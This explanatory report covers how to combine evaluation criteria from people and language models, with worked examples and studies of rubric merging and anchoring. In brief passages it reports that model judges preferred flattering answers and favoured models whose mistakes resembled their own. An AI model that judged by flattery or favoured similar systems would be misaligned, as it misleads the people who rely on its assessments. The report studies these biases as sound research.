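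Those numbers are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is naturally low. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, a threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original paper exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but neither paper compared the models with people.

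Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, made that comparison by asking 102 people and a range of models for creative uses of objects such as a book or a fork. Lists from different models were much more alike than those from different people, even when the researchers kept only one model from each family. Listing uses for a fork differs from listing requirements for medical advice, but together with the common core that Siro and colleagues found in models' criteria, this is good evidence that models overlap more than people do.

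### Do people and models make different mistakes?

The correlation between human and model errors matters most for a mixed rubric, but the evidence on it is the weakest. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that these errors were positively correlated in forecasting and social science. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

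Byun and Wilder also worked out when a person can be sure of gaining from a model's prediction. If the person knows exactly how the two sets of errors relate, almost any new information in the model's prediction is useful. Usually they don't know how good the model is. They can then guarantee an improvement only if

γ < δ × (variance of the person's error / variance of the person's predictions)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the model's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's prediction and the truth. If half the variance in the person's predictions is error and δ is 0.4, the condition requires γ to be below 0.2. The limit on γ is lower for a more accurate person, because they have less to gain from pooling. The condition assumes a linear combination of two predictions with normally distributed errors, so it applies better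 to averaging criterion weights than to deciding which criteria to include.

It also matters how correlated people's errors are with each other. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) simulates a procedure in which a person and a machine each make a decision and a second person breaks any tie. When people's errors are highly correlated with each other but not with the machine's, this procedure can beat a majority vote of people even if the machine is less accurate than they are. A model therefore adds more to a panel of pathologists who trained together than to one whose members already disagree for different reasons.

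### When some contributors are much better

The calculations above assume that all contributors are equally accurate, but the experiments with judges suggest that differences in accuracy matter as much as correlation. In Kohli's experiment, the majority vote of nine models was right on 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of items in three datasets, while the best single model was right on 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%.

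Hossain and colleagues combined six commercial models with five open-weight ones, which helped on safety questions but not on general ones. On general questions, this doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. The open-weight models averaged only 66% on these questions, against 92% for the three commercial models. On safety questions, the averages were closer, at 65% and 71%, and the mixed panel's majority was right more often than the smaller panel's, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

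Adding a contributor with independent mistakes helps only if that contributor is nearly as good as the rest. In a rubric for biopsies, for example, a model that is weak in pathology could have errors uncorrelated with the pathologists' errors and still make the weights worse.

### Biases that contributors share

Averaging does not remove a bias that panel members share, even if the panel is large and their errors are otherwise uncorrelated. Suppose models overvalue length by 1.0 on some scale and people overvalue it by 0.2. An equal mix overvalues it by 0.6, which is less than models alone but three times as much as people alone. The bias stays at 0.6 whether the panel has three of each or three hundred.

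The smaller random error of a mixed panel may or may not make up for this. If each contributor's errors also have a variance of 1 and the same correlations as before, the expected squared errors are:

| Panel | Bias squared | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 3 people and 3 models | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 6 models | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

The mixed panel would beat the three people only if the models' bias were below about 0.59. Biases in opposite directions cancel. If people undervalued length by 0.5 and models overvalued it by 0.5, an equal mix would value it correctly.

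The correlation r does not detect a constant bias, because it measures only how errors vary together around their averages. If every model gives every formatting criterion one point too many, their remaining errors can still be uncorrelated.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured some of these biases in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They made pairs of answers designed to differ in a single feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and compared which answers models and people chose. Models used as judges preferred the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people were split roughly evenly. Adding people to a panel of these models would therefore weaken the panel's preference for flattery.

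For list formatting, however, reward models, which assign the scores used in training, preferred the version with a list about as often as people did. In a sample of the data behind those models, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Pooling people and models would therefore keep most of that preference. Whether it counts as a bias depends on the task, since a list is sometimes easier to read. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, says that many such effects reflect human tendencies rather than annotator mistakes, and that they are hard to remove during data collection.

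These studies concern choices between answers. Someone who prefers a long answer won't necessarily write a criterion that rewards length, although the lay users and models in the nutrition study did ask for formatting.

### Keep every criterion or only the popular ones?

Pooling contributors means deciding which criteria to include as well as averaging their weights. A union keeps any criterion that at least one contributor proposed, while a vote keeps only those that several proposed.

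Suppose five contributors work independently, and each names a particular needed criterion with probability 0.4 and a particular spurious one, such as the use of headings, with probability 0.1. The union of their lists omits the needed criterion only if all five omit it, so the union includes it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. In the last two columns, the contributors' choices instead have a correlation of 0.6, because all five copy a single choice 60% of the time and decide independently otherwise.

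| Votes required | Needed, independent | Spurious, independent | Needed, correlated | Spurious, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 92% | 41% | 61% | 22% |
| 2 | 66% | 8% | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.9% | 37% | 6% |

With independent contributors, requiring three votes removes almost all the spurious criteria that the union includes, but also two thirds of the needed ones. For a task with ten needed criteria and twenty possible spurious ones, the union would contain about nine needed and eight spurious criteria on average, and the three-vote list would contain about three needed criteria and almost no spurious ones.

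Correlation between contributors weakens both methods. The union covers less because contributors overlook the same things, and votes become less informative because contributors also make the same unnecessary suggestions. With independent contributors, the needed criterion is 37 times as likely as the spurious one to get three votes. With a correlation of 0.6, it is only about six times as likely, which is not much better than the four to one for a single contributor. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating such agreement as independent confirmation. An editor who keeps a criterion because five similar models proposed it is making this mistake.

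Voting also tends to exclude criteria that mainly specialists would name, such as the dietitian's limit of 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Suppose one of the five contributors is an expert who names a criterion with probability 0.8, and the other four each name it with probability 0.1. The criterion then has an 87% chance of entering the union and a 4% chance of getting at least three votes.

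The 0.4 is realistic for models, since it is within the range of coverage Zhang and colleagues measured for automatic methods. The best of those methods, CheckEval, started from broad criteria that people had written. The probability for spurious criteria is much harder to estimate, because some of the unmatched generated criteria may have been good ones that the human annotators missed or dropped.

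### Collecting widely and selecting later

One way around the trade-off is to pool all the criteria and then prune them by some standard other than popularity. Tkachenko and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks. Using one selected draft gave an average correlation with expert-written rubrics of 0.364. Merging all the criteria from five drafts raised the correlation to 0.402 but lengthened the rubric from 20.6 to 103.2 criteria. Adding and removing criteria selectively produced a correlation of 0.428 with only 32.3 criteria.

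Keeping only the most frequently repeated criteria can discard useful ones. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) generated criteria for the kind of legal and business reviews that companies commission before a merger. GPT-5.6 produced 336 to 478 candidates for each of four test tasks, and these covered an average of 87.6% of the criteria in an expert's rubric. The researchers then ranked the candidates by how closely each resembled its five nearest neighbours, so that frequently repeated ideas came first. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of the expert criteria. Selecting candidates by consulting the expert rubric achieved the full 87.6% with no more than 60, so the ranking had placed useful criteria too low.

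When criteria are ranked by similarity, near-copies of one criterion can fill the top places, so the ranking is not quite a vote. Removing the near-copies first would probably have helped. Asking a model to prune the list did not solve the problem either. It removed useful rare criteria and lowered the combined measure of coverage and precision by about 0.10. A model may also be a poor choice for pruning if it tends to miss what the contributors miss. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

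Giving the model a different way to search did increase coverage. Going through the contracts clause by clause added 10 percentage points, and following each company or person across the documents added 9, while generating more criteria by the existing methods added at most 1.5. On the two tasks where the researchers could combine their pool with a rubric from a single request to the same model, coverage was 93.4% for the combination, 89.5% for the pool alone, and 82.9% for the single rubric alone. The exact percentages are uncertain because the same model also decided which criteria matched, with no human check. But the differences suggest that five contributors who each examine something different will find more than five who answer the same general question.

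## Ways of collecting criteria from people and models

Contributors who have seen each other's criteria tend to propose similar ones, so the order in which people and models work affects how much pooling their criteria can help. Developers mainly use three procedures. In the first, each person and each model writes criteria without seeing anyone else's, and the developer then pools them. In the second, a model drafts a complete rubric, and people approve, revise, delete or add criteria. In the third, people finish their own list before a model proposes additions, which they accept or reject.

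| | Separate lists | Model draft | People first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The request, perhaps with sample answers | The request and a model's draft | The request, then the people's finished list |
| What comes out | Several overlapping lists | One edited rubric | The people's list plus the additions they accept |
| Main cost | Everyone writes a full list, and someone has to merge them | Reviewing the draft | Writing a full list and reviewing the additions |
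| Independence | High until contributors talk | Low, because everyone starts from the draft | People are independent of the model, but the model has usually seen their list |

Suppose the pathologist in the biopsy example edits the model's list instead of writing one. The pathologist would probably delete the criterion for headings. But the model's list doesn't mention a repeat biopsy, and a pathologist who is busy checking the model's criteria may not think to add that a reply should mention one.

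### Separate lists from two model families

In an early example of pooled lists, the criteria came only from models. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) collected 1,024 difficult requests that real users had sent to chatbots for *WildBench*. For each request, they combined suggestions from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus into a checklist of five to ten questions, which they reviewed by hand.

They said they used a second model to reduce "the bias of using a single LLM as the evaluator", and elsewhere in the paper they mention that models tend to prefer their own outputs. Both reasons are about the judge, but the second model only helped write the criteria. GPT-4-Turbo did the judging alone, so it could still favour its own answers.

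With the checklists, the correlation between the benchmark's scores and ratings based on human votes rose from 0.905 to 0.925. Lin and colleagues did not compare these checklists with ones from a single model, so the gain from adding the second model family is unknown.

### Editing a model's draft

*Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to record what people change in a model's draft criteria. GPT-3.5 proposed criteria for three benchmarks and 252 everyday tasks, such as writing an email, and researchers experienced in text generation then edited them.

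| Task | Approved | Revised | Deleted | Missing, so added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for five-year-olds | 56.5% | 8.3% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Short stories | 54.8% | 9.7% | 32.3% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 25.0% | 0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Everyday tasks | 16.2% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 0.6% |

Many of the deleted criteria were redundant or did not fit the task. For the explanations, the editors deleted "avoid using technical terms or jargon" because another criterion already required simple language, and one about illustrations because the answers were only text. They added criteria for factual accuracy and coherence, although the paper's table gives no additions for this task. For a brief description of period dramas, they deleted the criteria for creativity and tone and added one for conciseness.

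Editing took about five minutes and cost about $2.50 per task. The editors removed far more than they added. When Zhang and colleagues had people write rubrics from scratch, the generated rubrics missed 46 to 74% of the human criteria. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different tasks and models and Li's criteria were broader. Still, the near-zero rate of additions suggests that Li's editors overlooked some omissions. Li's study can't confirm this, because no experts wrote criteria without seeing the draft.

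For the more recent benchmark *PPT-EVAL*, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) put much more work into each draft. They wrote rubrics for 120 PowerPoint tasks, such as sorting a table or adding a slide. Either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 apparently drafted each rubric, so the developers did not pool lists from both models. Most criteria came with a short program to check them, and some of these programs called a model.

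Six experts then reviewed the drafts in two rounds. In the first, each expert revised the rubrics for about 20 tasks. In the second, they corrected each other's rubrics. They also tested the rubrics on different levels of completion, from no progress to a perfect result. The work took about 150 hours, or 75 minutes per task.

The experts had to fix more than 81% of the draft rubrics. One task was to rearrange a slide into three columns, including a new one on how unilateral and bilateral cases of an eye condition differ. The draft had a criterion for the three-column layout, but none for whether the content was in columns or covered the difference, so the experts added both. In other rubrics they removed redundant criteria and replaced programs that did not work. Editors can therefore find omissions, at least when they have time and can try the rubric on examples.

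On 30 tasks, the edited rubrics ranked trial solutions much as the annotators expected, with a Spearman correlation of 0.84. Gandhi and colleagues do not report this correlation for the unedited drafts, so the benefit of the 150 hours is hard to estimate.

### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees. Someone editing a draft rubric may therefore keep its existing criteria and fail to add those it lacks.

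The closest experiment collected lists of topics instead of criteria. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to identify the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked alone, and two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4. Each pair then agreed on a joint list.

| | First expert | Second expert | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model's list | 14 | 21 | 27 |
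| With the model's list | 14 | 12 | 12 |

The two experts who had the model's list mostly grouped or removed its topics and proposed few of their own. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these, including civil society advocacy and policing, were completely absent from the model's list and came from the two experts who had worked without it.

The difference between the joint lists overstates the effect. The pair without the model's list had 8 topics in common and kept all 27 distinct topics. The other pair had 6 in common, which implies 20 distinct topics, but cut these to 12. Some of the difference could also be personal style, since each group had only two experts.

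In the second part of the experiment, experts assigned topics from the final list to paragraphs of new interviews. This part gives stronger evidence because each expert worked both with and without the model's suggestions. The suggestions more than doubled their speed, from 96 to 225 words per minute, but also changed their answers. On average, experts agreed with 44% of the model's labels when they had not seen them and 71% when they had.

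Nobody appears to have run a similar comparison for rubrics, but a calculation shows how much anchoring could matter. Suppose a model's draft includes a needed criterion with probability 0.5, and a person writing from scratch names it with probability 0.4. If the draft omits the criterion, suppose someone editing the draft adds it with probability only 0.1, which is a guess. The table shows how often the pooled rubric contains the criterion, assuming contributors work independently.

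| Number of people | Separate lists from people and the model | People edit the model's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 89% | 64% |
| 5 | 96% | 70% |

Under these assumptions, five editors together cover only as much as one person who writes a list before seeing the model's. If editors added missing criteria as readily as people writing from scratch, the two columns would be identical. Separate lists also bring in more unnecessary criteria, which someone then has to remove.

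Studies of other kinds of editing suggest that anchoring is common but not inevitable. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), Do, Mirani and colleagues had 30 beginners write spoken descriptions of videos for blind viewers, both from scratch and from AI drafts. Better drafts saved time, but editors sometimes stayed close to the existing wording and missed subtle errors. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that AI-written abstracts still differed from human-written ones after an average of 300 edits each. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), by contrast, climate experts kept most of the sentences in an AI draft but added so much that most of the final text was new.

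A shared draft can also make editors agree more without making them more accurate. In a later experiment by Li and colleagues, annotators who edited a model's scores agreed with each other more than annotators who scored from scratch (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 versus 0.64). Li and colleagues attribute this partly to fewer outlying judgements. But people who start from the same scores would probably agree more even if those scores were wrong.

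### People first, then a model

Having people write criteria first avoids most of this problem and still uses the model to find omissions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what messages reveal about their writers, used this order for labelling, showing annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own first judgements. The model then identified some cases they had overlooked, such as an Italian message complaining that something did not look vegetarian.

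Experts can contribute to a rubric without writing the criteria themselves. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), they criticise a product's answers, and a model uses their comments to revise an existing rubric. The model keeps or strengthens each criterion and adds new ones only where the comments reveal a gap. Tkachenko and colleagues' system can also use experts' notes, critiques or model answers when drafting a rubric. This saves experts time, but they should check the result because the model may misinterpret their comments.

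Letting a model add criteria is safer than letting it rewrite them. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark with 2,593 human-written criteria for research reports, agreement between human and model judges fell by 15 to 20% when a model expanded each criterion with qualifiers and examples. Including concrete examples in the human-written criteria raised agreement by 2 to 4%. The paper suggests that the model's rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

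A model can also comment on a human-written rubric without changing it. In *iRULER* (2026), people designed rubrics with one of three kinds of feedback from a model. Their rubrics received an average quality rating of 86.3 when the feedback included scores with explanations, 79.7 when it included scores without explanations, and 78.4 when it was plain text. But models also assigned these quality ratings, so some of the improvement may come from people adopting the models' preferences.

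### Negotiating the criteria

People who have written separate lists can discuss them before combining them. To find out how teams do this, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (*MultEval*, 2026) interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in teams. Developers or project leads usually made the final decisions. One interviewee said they chose only the criteria they thought the model could apply correctly. Domain experts wanted to consult colleagues, but two also wanted time to think before talking to a group.

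The researchers then built MultEval, a website where a team develops criteria together. A user tries out a new or reworded criterion in a private workspace, where a model applies it to sample answers. The user then submits it as a proposal, if possible with an example that shows why the change matters. Colleagues vote and comment on the proposal, and an administrator accepts or rejects it. The site can show the most dissimilar answers first to bring out disagreements early.

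MultEval also labels the likely source of a disagreement as meaning, expectations about how the criterion works, information, goals or taste. These labels are at best a starting point for discussion, because people also struggle to assign them. Two researchers independently labelled 40 test proposals, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.48 for meaning, 0.41 for goals and close to zero for the other three.

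Chiang and colleagues tested the site with one team of four teaching experts, who wrote criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors. Each expert first wrote alone for ten minutes. The team then had 30 minutes on a video call to produce a shared set. Before using the site, they spent about ten minutes comparing their lists, agreeing on vocabulary and removing duplicates.

One member estimated that a person working alone would have produced two or three criteria instead of the seven the group wrote. But four people with two or three criteria each would have eight to twelve before removing duplicates, so pooling without discussion could explain the increase.

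The clearer benefit of negotiation is that people can correct each other. For example, a colleague might have fixed the mathematics teacher's criterion that overlooked the student's wrong equation, whereas averaging would only have reduced the criterion's weight. Discussion also helps a team use the same word for the same requirement.

Working as a group makes members' judgements less independent. If one confident member persuades three others, four votes for a criterion may represent only one person's judgement. The teaching experts disagreed little, and the administrator accepted proposals without further review. That may have been because they had already discussed the criteria, or because they shared an employer and a profession. Chiang and colleagues call the team a best case for collaboration, but its members disagreed about whether the administrator should decide which criteria to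 keep or just handle logistics.

The case study did not compare scores from the negotiated criteria with scores from the separate lists, so it can't show whether the gain outweighs the loss. Teams can keep some of the benefits of both methods by saving each person's list before they negotiate the final criteria, so that they have a record of who proposed what independently.

### Sample answers and the number of contributors

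Sample answers help people notice missing requirements, but they also make contributors' lists more alike, as the two rounds in the nutrition and mathematics study showed. The best compromise is probably to collect a first list from the request alone, save it, and then show answers and invite changes. The answers should include bad ones and come from several models, so that one model's habits do not become the standard.

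Contributors should draft their criteria before they see a model judge's ratings. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared a chatbot's answers with a model judge's ratings and disagreed with some of its rankings, so they made their criteria more descriptive. Seeing the ratings helps people fix unclear wording, but it could also lead them to drop requirements that the judge handles badly.

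No experiment has established the best number of contributors. The earlier calculations suggest starting with three to five people and one or two models, since most of the benefit came from the first model. People with different kinds of knowledge are likely to add more than people with the same training, so for the biopsy question, two pathologists and two former patients would probably be better than four pathologists.

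A developer can also choose the next contributor as the lists come in, by counting how many new criteria each person or model adds. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, one expert working without the model's list found 21 topics. The other found 14, of which only 6 were new. When another person from the same type of source adds almost nothing, the next contributor should come from a different type.

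## Merging several lists into one

Separately written lists overlap, contradict each other and vary in style, so someone has to turn them into a single list before a judge can use them. Whether a person or a model does it, the work consists of eight steps:

1. Split any criterion that contains more than one requirement.
2. Rewrite each criterion as a full sentence that a judge can check without seeing the rest of the list.
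3. Find criteria that mean the same thing.
4. Join them under the clearest wording.
5. Resolve contradictions.
6. Keep valid criteria that only one contributor proposed.
7. Give every criterion a provenance tag, a label that records who proposed it.
8. Review the merged list against the originals.

Splitting criteria matters because a yes-or-no criterion gives no partial credit. One question in *PanCanBench*, the pancreatic cancer benchmark, is whether a vegan diet stalls the disease. The rubric for that question gives 3 points each for mentioning three related digestive problems: a lack of pancreatic enzymes, diabetes and a blocked bile duct. A reply that mentions two earns 6 of the 9 points, but would earn none if a single 9-point criterion covered all three.

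### A worked example

Suppose the pathologist and the former patient each jot down two criteria for the biopsy question, and two models do the same:

| ID | Contributor | Raw criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Pathologist | Says that a repeat biopsy may be needed and gives a reason for an inconclusive sample | 5 |
| P2 | Pathologist | Not an all-clear | 1 |
| F1 | Former patient | Opens by saying this is not a diagnosis of cancer | 5 |
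| F2 | Former patient | No medical terms | 3 |
| A1 | Model A | Mentions that the doctor may want another tissue sample | 3 |
| A2 | Model A | Uses the correct medical terms | 1 |
| B1 | Model B | Reassures the patient that they do not have cancer | 3 |
| B2 | Model B | Advises discussing next steps with a doctor | 5 |

P1 contains two requirements, so it becomes two criteria, one for the repeat biopsy and one for the reason. F1 stays whole, even though it specifies both a statement and its position, because the former patient wanted to read this statement before anything else. A reply that leaves it to the last paragraph fails the criterion.

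Most of the rewriting is routine, but "not an all-clear" is ambiguous. A judge could pass any reply that avoids calling the result an all-clear, even if it never raises the subject. The pathologist wanted a warning, so P2 becomes "The reply says that an inconclusive result does not rule out cancer."

The editor decides whether two criteria mean the same thing by looking for a reply that would pass one and fail the other. No such reply exists for A1 and the first half of P1, since taking another tissue sample is a repeat biopsy, so the editor joins them and keeps the pathologist's wording. F1 and B1 differ, though they look just as similar, because a reply that says "this is not a diagnosis of cancer" passes F1 and fails B1, which requires the reply to say that the patient is free of cancer.

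B1 also contradicts P2. The pathologist can settle this because it is a question of fact. An inconclusive sample can't rule out cancer, so the editor deletes B1.

F2 and A2 also contradict each other, but over a preference. It is better for the editor to ask the former patient what the problem was than to write a compromise such as "uses appropriate language", which is too vague for the judge to apply. If the former patient says that they had to look up "atypia" but would have been happy with the word if the reply had explained it, F2 becomes "The reply explains every medical term it uses in everyday language." The editor deletes A2, because a reply should not earn points simply for using technical terms.

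The final list has six criteria:

| Merged criterion | Provenance tag | Original weights |
|---|---|---|
| The reply says that a repeat biopsy may be needed. | P1, A1 | P1: 5; A1: 3 |
| The reply gives a reason why a biopsy can be inconclusive. | P1 | P1: 5 |
| The reply says that an inconclusive result does not rule out cancer. | P2 | P2: 1 |
| The reply opens by saying that an inconclusive result is not a diagnosis of cancer. | F1 | F1: 5 |
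| The reply explains every medical term it uses in everyday language. | F2, revised | F2: 3 |
| The reply advises the patient to discuss next steps with a doctor. | B2 | B2: 5 |

The tag on the fifth criterion leaves out A2 because none of model A's criteria required explanations. Listing A2 would make the criterion look more widely supported than it is. The weights also need attention, because the pathologist gave P1 5 points in total and each of its two halves is now worth 5.

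*From Structure to Validity* (2026) has a useful review prompt for having a model compare a revised rubric with the original and list any requirement that was lost, weakened, broadened or duplicated. Here the reviewer should find that B1 and A2 are gone and F2 is weaker, which are all intentional changes. A reviewer can also work criterion by criterion, as in *APTER* (2026), where a model checks for compound and overlapping criteria and marks each criterion as keep, modify or delete. Comparing the merged list with the originals won't reveal that all four contributors forgot to ask which organ the sample came from.

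### Finding matches in long lists

After splitting, the example has nine criteria, or 36 pairs, which one person can compare in a few minutes. The five drafts that Tkachenko and colleagues pooled had 103 criteria per task on average, or about 5,250 pairs. Developers therefore often use embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. In *PReMISE* (2026), a program groups criteria by their embeddings, and a model then writes one criterion for each group.

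Embeddings are good for finding criteria that might be merged but bad for deciding whether to merge them, because contradictory criteria are often about the same thing. For example, "No medical terms" and "uses the correct medical terms" would probably end up in the same group.

Automatic checks on the merged list have the same problem. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) merges criteria from several runs of GPT-4o into six criteria. It counts a term from the original criteria as covered if its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.80 to that of any term in the merged rubric. This check can reveal that a topic has disappeared, but it can miss a complete change in what the rubric requires on a topic that remains.

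### Human criteria merged by a model

*PanCanBench* documents its merging unusually well and includes the full prompt. It contains 282 questions that patients and carers sent to the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, an American charity. The researchers divided the questions into five groups and assigned each group to two oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists). The two fellows wrote their criteria independently, but both could see sample answers from the same four models.

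The guidelines required the fellows to write criteria that even an undergraduate could apply. Each criterion had to be a complete sentence, so "Discuss with oncologist" became "The response should recommend that the user discuss this case with an oncologist." A criterion could be worth as much as 10 points, or as little as −10 for misleading content.

The researchers then used two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to find ambiguous wording. Both models scored the same answers with each fellow's rubric. If their scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, GPT-4.1 rewrote the rubric, using the answers and the two sets of judgements.

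One question was whether any studies had tested high-dose vitamin C infusions alongside chemotherapy. A fellow's 10-point criterion stated only that high-dose vitamin C has not been proven to improve outcomes in pancreatic or any other cancer. One grader gave an answer 0 points because it did not mention that the evidence was inconclusive, while the other gave the same answer all 10 because it did not support the treatment. The revised criterion begins "The response should explicitly state that", so an answer can no longer earn the points just by not supporting the treatment. Comparing two models' scores reveals wording that they interpret differently, but not wording that both misinterpret in the same way.

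As a further check, the researchers used the revised rubrics to compare a larger and a smaller model from each of two model families. They expected the larger model to do at least as well as the smaller one. If it didn't, the rubric might be flawed, though a larger model can also give a worse answer.

The model that merged the two fellows' lists had strict instructions. It had to:

- add no new medical content and leave the points unchanged;
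- split compound criteria and give each part the original's ID;
- merge two criteria only if they meant the same thing;
- list the origin of each merged criterion and the points each fellow had given it;
- put shared criteria first, then those from only one fellow.

Even so, the paper's example of a merge contains some questionable changes. One fellow's 10-point criterion required an answer to explain resectability (whether a surgeon can remove the tumour) and to say that surgery is preferred when possible. The other fellow's 3-point criterion required the answer to say that treatment combines several methods, and to include surgery. The model produced a joint criterion for surgery as the preferred option for resectable tumours, and a separate one for resectability.

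The joint criterion is stricter than the second fellow's. An answer that only lists surgery among the treatments would meet the second fellow's criterion but fail the joint one. The merged list also appears to omit the requirement to say that treatment combines several methods. Each of the two new criteria carries the first fellow's full 10 points, so 10 points have become 20.

A third fellow therefore reviewed every merged list, decided which criteria to keep and set the final points. The finished benchmark has 3,130 criteria, about 11 per question. The guidelines' example rubric for the vitamin C question has 12 criteria, worth 44 points in total. It gives 1 point each for a trial's phase, whether it was randomised, the number of patients in each arm and the stage of their disease, rather than points for a good description of the trials. It gives the most points, 10 each, for saying that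 a leading set of American cancer guidelines does not recommend the treatment and for advising patients to consult their oncologist first.

All the criteria in *PanCanBench* came from people, and models only reworded and merged them, so its rubrics are pooled but not mixed in this report's terms. They show that a model can do much of the editing under expert supervision, but they are not evidence for adding a model's own criteria to a human list.

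Two fellows graded answers to 40 of the questions, using 424 criteria, to test GPT-5 as the judge. Cohen's kappa was 0.518 between the fellows and averaged 0.528 between GPT-5 and each fellow, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. But both figures are moderate, even though the criteria had been through two rounds of rewording and an expert review. They also don't measure whether the merged lists contained the right criteria.

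GPT-5 wrote the rubrics that raised average scores by 17.9 points, using the same guidelines and a similar set of sample answers. Under its rubrics, the top model, Grok-4, reached 95.2%, and 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking. GPT-5's rubrics might therefore be good enough for ranking models, but they would make the answers look much more complete than the specialists considered them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of merging, because the human rubrics had two authors and a reviewer, while GPT-5 worked alone.

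### Removing only exact duplicates

Some researchers don't merge criteria by meaning. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Multi-Role Rubric Generation, in which one model writes criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model is given the question and a sample answer, usually writes three to seven criteria, and weights them from 1 to 3. A program then combines the lists and deletes a criterion only if its text is identical to an earlier one.

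One question asked for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. When the model wrote a rubric as a single general evaluator, it gave 3 points for listing all the companies. The multi-role rubric gave 3 points for admitting that covering them all is impractical and limiting the scope, and another 3 for acknowledging that the request is too broad. These two requirements are almost the same, but both stayed because their wording differs.

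Fu and colleagues give two reasons for leaving such near-duplicates alone. A model that merges criteria has to judge which ones are redundant or in conflict, and its biases can affect those judgments. Also, a point that several roles raise independently may be especially important, and merging the copies would reduce its influence on the score.

In a test of this, a model merged the five lists into one. The table shows how often scores based on the merged list identified the correct answer. Most RewardBench-2 questions have one correct answer and three wrong ones, while JudgeBench uses pairs of answers.

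| Benchmark and model | Single evaluator | Five roles, exact duplicates removed | Five roles, consolidated by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench-2, Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| RewardBench-2, Qwen2.5 7B | 50.7% | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| RewardBench-2, Qwen2.5 32B | 54.9% | 65.3% | 59.2% |
| JudgeBench, Qwen2.5 3B | 40.9% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| JudgeBench, Qwen2.5 7B | 35.1% | 56.9% | 43.7% |
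| JudgeBench, Qwen2.5 32B | 47.4% | 65.1% | 57.1% |

Consolidation removed between 45% and 76% of the gain from using five roles. With two other models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, it lowered performance by more than 12 points on both benchmarks. This drop was larger than the gain from the five roles, so these models would have done better with a single evaluator's rubric.

Having more criteria explains only part of the benefit of the roles. When the 3B model wrote five rubrics as a general evaluator and the researchers pooled them in the same way, it scored 43.9% on RewardBench-2 and 45.1% on JudgeBench, well below the 51.2% and 55.1% it scored with five roles. No single role scored above 37.8% on RewardBench-2 or 44.8% on JudgeBench. The multi-role rubrics also worked better as a reward in training. A 3B model trained with them scored 32.1% on the hardest part of HealthBench, compared with 28.7%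 for one trained with single-evaluator rubrics and 25.6% before training.

The case against consolidation is weaker than the table suggests, because the prompt didn't only instruct the model to merge duplicates. It also instructed the model to delete both criteria whenever two contradicted each other, and to aim for no more than 20 in total. Five roles with three to seven criteria each produce 15 to 35, so the limit alone could have led the model to remove good ones.

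Ties may also have contributed. Guessing would score 50% on JudgeBench, but the single evaluator's rubrics scored lower than that with all three Qwen models. This is probably because a short list of yes-or-no criteria often gives two answers the same score and because a tie counts as a failure. Shortening the list produces more ties even if no important requirement is lost.

The argument about agreement between roles also has a flaw, because the same model plays all five roles and they therefore count as one contributor. If the user and the educator both ask for a definition, the definition may be important, or the model may just tend to ask for definitions.

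Tkachenko and colleagues also found that their rubrics agreed better with the experts' when they pooled every criterion from five drafts, including repeats. In another version, a model added to the best draft only those criteria from the other four that it judged missing. This lengthened the rubric from 20.6 to 23.9 criteria, but its correlation with expert rubrics was 0.362, no better than the best draft's 0.364.

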